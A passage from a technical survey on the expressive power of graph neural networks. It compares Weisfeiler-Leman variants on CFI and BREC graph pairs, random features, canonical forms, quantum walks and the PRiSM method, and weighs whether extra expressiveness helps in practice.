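The claim that 3-WL on the line graph is strictly stronger than ordinary 3-WL has two parts, which need different kinds of evidence. The first part is that it separates every pair of graphs that ordinary 3-WL separates. This covers all pairs, so it needed a proof, which Yang also checked in the proof assistant Lean. The second part is that it separates some pair that ordinary 3-WL does not. This needs only one example, and the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph provide it. In the line graph, the common neighbours of two disjoint edges $ab$ and $cd$ are whichever of the edges $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ exist. There are four exactly when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ form a 4-clique. Each 4-clique has three pairs of opposite edges, or six ordered pairs. The rook's graph has eight 4-cliques, so it has $8 \times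 6 = 48$ ordered pairs of disjoint edges with four common neighbours. The Shrikhande graph has no 4-cliques, so it has no such pairs.

On BREC, the exact tests compare as follows:

| Test | Basic | Regular | Extension | CFI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| 3-WL on the line graph | 60 | 139 | 100 | 60 | 359 |
| 4-WL | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 |

The 60 CFI pairs are the same in the first two rows. An untrained five-layer network modelled on the line-graph test, with vectors of 32 numbers, gave the same answer as the exact test on all 400 pairs.

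Yang proves that neither the line-graph test nor 4-WL bounds the other, using one pair of graphs for each direction. From the BREC numbers alone, the line-graph test would seem to lie between 3-WL and 4-WL, since 4-WL separates every pair that the line-graph test separates and 21 more.

4-WL cannot separate the compact CFI pair over $K_5$, but the line-graph test does so after two rounds. Each graph in the pair has 40 vertices and 320 edges. The untwisted graph contains $2^{10-5+1} = 64$ copies of $K_5$, and the twisted graph contains none. 4-WL corresponds to a game with four pebbles on vertices, which always leave at least one of the five gadgets free for the twist. 3-WL on the line graph corresponds to a game with three pebbles on edges. Each edge of the compact form joins two gadgets, so three edges can touch all five. The line-graph test stores $320^2 = 102{,}400$ colours per graph,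 while 5-WL, the lowest ordinary level that separates the pair, stores 2,560,000 in its folklore form.

The opposite example comes from Steiner triple systems of order 13. Such a system has 13 points and 26 blocks of three points each, and every two points lie together in exactly one block. Its incidence graph has a vertex for each point and each block and joins every point to its blocks, which gives 39 vertices and 78 edges. To get two different systems, Yang starts with one and replaces the blocks

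$$\{0,1,4\},\ \{0,2,7\},\ \{1,7,9\},\ \{2,4,9\} \quad\text{with}\quad \{0,1,7\},\ \{0,2,4\},\ \{1,4,9\},\ \{2,7,9\}.$$

Both sets of blocks cover the same pairs of points, so the result is again a Steiner triple system. Four blocks arranged like this on six points form a Pasch configuration. The original system has 13 Pasch configurations and the new one has 8, so the systems are not isomorphic.

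4-WL separates the two incidence graphs, but the line-graph test does not. It stops with seven colours for pairs of edges, where an edge is a point together with one of its blocks. Two edges can be equal, share their point, or share their block. Otherwise, the first edge's point lies in the second's block, the second's point lies in the first's block, the blocks meet in some other point, or the blocks are disjoint. The number of pairs of each colour is the same for every Steiner triple system of order 13, regardless of its Pasch configurations.

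The $K_5$ pair also shows that the choice between the original and compact forms of the CFI construction can matter for methods outside the $k$-WL hierarchy. For $k$-WL with $k \geq 3$, the two forms over the same base graph have the same level. The line-graph test separates the compact pairs over $K_4$ and $K_5$ but none of the 40 BREC pairs whose base graphs have treewidth 3 or more, and BREC's graphs appear, from their sizes, to use the original form. A likely reason for the difference is that an edge in the original form contains at most one inner vertex, so three edges reach the inner vertices of at most three gadgets, just as three pebbles on vertices would. Yang makes no claim about CFI families beyond the tested pairs. Anyone reporting a result for a new kind of method should name the form used and, if possible, test both.

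### Random vertex features

Some methods exceed a Weisfeiler-Leman bound by adding information that the tests do not use. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists positional encodings and vertex identifiers among the ways to exceed the 1-WL limit. It is unsurprising when such a method separates a hard CFI pair, so it is more useful to know what the method loses by adding this information.

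If every vertex starts with a random number, message passing can in principle separate any pair of non-isomorphic graphs. On a CFI pair in the original form, the numbers could serve as the arbitrary names $a$ and $b$ required for the parity count. However, the network's output can then vary between runs on the same graph, and isomorphic graphs are only guaranteed the same *distribution* of outputs.

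A fair test therefore uses new random numbers for every renumbered copy and every evaluation, and scores the trained network on draws not used in training. If each graph keeps its own fixed numbers, a network can memorise them and "separate" two copies of the same graph. BREC's statistical test uses fresh draws but compares only the average outputs. A network whose outputs have the same average on both graphs but a wider spread on one would fail, even though its output distributions differ. The number of draws should also be reported, since more draws can raise the score.

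Graph neural networks with random features still have limits. *On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) accounts for floating-point precision and places graph neural networks, including those with random features or position encodings, within the circuit class TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits in this class have a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, some of which test whether enough of their inputs are 1. They can compute parities, so the bound does not rule out the parity count on a CFI pair.

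### Canonical numbering and symmetry

A canonical numbering lists the vertices in an order that depends only on the graph's structure, so isomorphic graphs get identical adjacency matrices. A network that reads this matrix can separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Solvers such as nauty usually compute these numberings quickly, but a short running time isn't guaranteed. The method is also unstable, because deleting one edge can change the entire numbering, so the network may receive completely different matrices for two almost identical graphs.

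The fair comparison for a network that uses canonical numbering is a program with no network that computes the canonical matrices of both graphs in a pair and checks whether they are equal. This program separates all 400 BREC pairs, so a perfect score with canonical numbering measures the solver. One can learn about the network by testing how well its predictions hold up after small changes to the graph.

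The readout of Talhi and colleagues uses a solver to compute the graph's symmetries, then uses those symmetries to split the vertex vectors into components, which it summarises separately. With untrained message-passing networks, it separates the CFI pairs over $K_3$ and $K_4$. The two graphs in each pair have very different numbers of symmetries. For $K_3$, the graph made of two triangles has 72 and the hexagon has 12. For $K_4$, the rook's graph has 1,152 and the Shrikhande graph has 192. Talhi and colleagues state that their method cannot, on its own, separate graphs with identical symmetry groups.

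CFI pairs with this property are easy to build. The Frucht graph has 12 vertices of degree 3, treewidth 3 and no symmetries apart from the identity. In the original form of the construction, the two graphs of its CFI pair have 120 vertices each and the same $2^{18-12+1} = 128$ symmetries, vertex for vertex. The pair is at the same Weisfeiler-Leman level as the one over $K_4$, but its two graphs lack the difference in symmetry that the readout can use. In NetworkX, `nx.frucht_graph()` returns the base graph.

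### Quantum walks

In a quantum walk, particles move along the edges of a graph according to quantum mechanics, and a measurement finds them at certain vertices with certain probabilities. *Multiparticle quantum walks for distinguishing hard graphs* (Kasture, Acheche and colleagues, 2025) studies walks of $k$ particles that can never share a vertex. The state of the system evolves on a much larger graph, whose vertices are the sets of $k$ positions and whose edges are the moves of a single particle. To compare two graphs, one sorts the probabilities for each and adds up the differences between the two lists.

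They argue that $k$ particles can separate the CFI pair over $K_{k+1}$, a pair that $k$-WL cannot separate, if the walk starts in an equal superposition of all positions. The untwisted graph contains sets of $k+1$ inner vertices, one from each gadget, in which every two vertices are as close as inner vertices of different gadgets can be. These sets are copies of the base graph, and the twisted graph has none. Because particles cannot share a vertex, the number of routes open to them depends on how close together they are. Just $k-1$ particles are enough if the walk starts from definite positions and the experimenter repeats it for every choice of positions.

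Simulations confirmed this up to $k = 3$. The sorted probabilities differed by a total of 0.0018 on the original pair over $K_4$, with 40 vertices and 9,880 possible positions for three particles, and by 0.4994 on the pair over $K_3$. Bosons that do not interact, and so can share a vertex, gave no difference beyond rounding errors on either pair.

The simulations compute the probabilities exactly, but a real device has to estimate them from repeated measurements. By a rough calculation, estimating 9,880 probabilities well enough to detect a total difference of 0.0018 takes about $9{,}880 / 0.0018^2$, or three billion, measurements. A fair test would take into account both this number and the device's noise. It should also use base graphs that are not complete, since the argument covers only complete graphs. Kasture and colleagues conclude that the walks resemble $k$-WL in both their power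 and the computation they require. The walks may need less memory, because a device with $N$ atoms can hold the $k$ particles without storing a graph with about $N^k$ vertices.

### Graphs with a simple spectrum

The Weisfeiler-Leman tests also fail on some multigraphs that are much less symmetric than CFI pairs. Graphs with a *simple spectrum*, whose adjacency matrices have no repeated eigenvalues, have less symmetry, and algorithms can test them for isomorphism in cubic time. In May 2026, Hordan and colleagues proved that for every $k$, there are two non-isomorphic multigraphs with a simple spectrum and only on the order of $k$ vertices that $k$-WL does not separate. Multigraphs may have several edges between the same two vertices. It is still open whether some fixed $k$ is enough for ordinary graphs with a simple spectrum.

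CFI graphs have highly repeated eigenvalues, so they do not prove the result directly. Hordan and colleagues instead turn the CFI pattern into eigenvectors. In a gadget of degree 3, write +1 if a vertex's set contains an edge and −1 if it does not, and add a column of ones:

| Vertex | Constant | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
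| {2,3} | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries add up to 0. The proof combines these small tables into one large matrix. Each base edge has two columns, one with these signs at both ends and one with the signs reversed at one end. Another $n$ columns are constant on each gadget. A 3-regular base graph with $n$ vertices has $3n/2$ edges, which give $3n$ columns, so there are $3n + n = 4n$ orthogonal columns in total. The compact CFI graph also has $4n$ vertices, so the columns form a complete set of eigenvectors.

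One can now choose $4n$ distinct integers as eigenvalues and compute the matrix with these eigenvectors and eigenvalues. If the eigenvalue of the all-ones column is large enough, all entries are non-negative integers, and the matrix describes a multigraph. The construction uses only information that $k$-WL can already compute from the CFI graphs, so $k$-WL still cannot distinguish the two multigraphs.

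To close this gap, Hordan and colleagues propose a canonical form for the eigenvectors, called PRiSM. Without repeated eigenvalues, each eigenvector is determined up to its sign, so only the signs and the order of the vertices are arbitrary. PRiSM fixes them in four steps:

1. **Partition.** Group the vertices by the absolute values of their entries in the eigenvectors.
2. **Refine.** Split the groups further by colour refinement, using products of entries that do not depend on the signs.
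3. **Solve.** Choose the signs so that every group contains a vertex with no negative entries. This is a system of linear equations modulo 2.
4. **Match.** Sort the vertices by their entries, which now have definite signs.

The third step uses Gaussian elimination modulo 2, which tests of fixed dimension cannot simulate on CFI pairs. Hordan and colleagues prove that the result is a valid canonical form for every graph with a simple spectrum, and that a suitable network applied to this form can approximate every invariant function on such graphs. Like other canonical forms, the form is discontinuous, and for graphs with repeated eigenvalues it is only a heuristic.

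On the 360 BREC pairs that Hordan and colleagues used, PRiSM with a simple network separated 212, and two earlier canonical forms separated 199 each. All three methods separated only 3 of the 100 CFI pairs, which the researchers expected because CFI graphs have so many repeated eigenvalues. A method can therefore be complete on a large class of graphs and still fail on almost every CFI pair. Random graphs almost never have repeated eigenvalues, so the low CFI score is weak evidence about how well PRiSM would work in many applications.

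### Do such tests matter in practice?

*1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) found that 1-WL identifies almost all graphs in most standard datasets, and that the best accuracy a model bounded by 1-WL could reach is often close to 100%. On such data, a network that can separate CFI pairs has almost no graphs to distinguish that 1-WL cannot.

The best recent experiment on this side suggests that extra expressiveness may not help even when the task depends on structure. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, generated 3,000 random graphs and labelled each by whether its number of cycles of length 3 and 4 was above or below the median. All the models fitted the training data with more than 99% accuracy, but they did very differently on new graphs:

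| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| Message passing with counts of 3-cycles | 86.6% |
| Message passing with counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| Message passing with counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local 2-FGNN, a local version of 2-FWL | 84.5% |

The last three networks are strictly more expressive than message passing and can count the relevant cycles, yet they gained at most 1.3 percentage points. The networks that did well received the relevant counts as input. This is good evidence that the right features matter more than general expressive power. The evidence that too much expressiveness does harm is weaker. The local 2-FGNN is only 0.4 points below message passing, well within the variation between runs, and the longer cycle counts lowered the score by 1.3 points.

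Maskey and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error. It depends on the model's complexity and on how far the test graphs are from the training graphs, measured by the structure the model can detect. A more expressive model detects more differences, so this distance can grow even if the extra differences are unrelated to the labels. This is a plausible way that greater expressiveness could increase test error, but the bound's values are on the order of 10<sup>4</sup> for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Maskey and colleagues call such bounds qualitative guidelines.

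Expressive networks do better in other experiments. Yu and colleagues report errors for predicting six counts of cycles and related patterns in whole graphs: 0.146 to 0.358 for message passing, 0.003 to 0.020 for the local 2-FGNN, and at most 0.001 for FloydNet. The local 2-FGNN did far better than message passing here but no better in the experiment of Maskey and colleagues, although both tasks depend on counting cycles. The difference may be because an exact count gives the network much more information about each training graph than a binary label does.

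Chemistry is the usual example of an application in which the limit matters. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), expressiveness is what limits the prediction of molecular properties that depend on counting rings, whereas many tasks about single vertices suffer more from a lack of data or from over-smoothing, in which the vertex vectors become too similar. The measured gains on molecules are mixed:

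- Hordan and colleagues found that PRiSM was best or tied for best in five of six comparisons with other ways of handling eigenvectors. On the ZINC dataset its error was 0.110 against 0.121 to 0.126 with one type of network, but 0.103 against 0.104 to 0.106 with another, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.
- The symmetry-based readout of Talhi and colleagues raised the score on the MolHIV dataset from 0.712 to 0.776, and to 0.792 in combination with ordinary summation. On ZINC it increased the error from 0.382 to 0.612.

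None of these results shows that separating more graphs caused the improvement. Maskey and colleagues point out that more expressive models have beaten standard ones even on benchmarks where they separate no additional graphs, so those gains must have another source, such as features that are easier to learn from. This supports the sceptics' view of what drives accuracy. It is also the best argument for CFI pairs, because accuracy on ordinary data can change for too many other reasons to measure expressiveness. In a CFI pair, the level needed to separate the two graphs is known from a proof, and the builder can change it while keeping the graphs' size and degree fixed. A model bounded by a test that cannot separate the pair has no statistical clue to use instead.

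To check whether a limit found this way affects a particular application, one can run 1-WL on the dataset, including the vertex labels, and group the graphs that it does not separate. If a group contains seven toxic molecules and three harmless ones, every model bounded by 1-WL misclassifies at least three of them. Adding these minimums over all groups gives the smallest number of errors such a model can make on this dataset. If that number is close to zero, a network's success on CFI pairs is no reason to expect better predictions. If it is large, the same calculation with 3-WL shows how much a stronger network could gain. Most molecules are planar graphs, and 4-WL separates all non-isomorphic planar graphs, so higher levels cannot improve the result for them.
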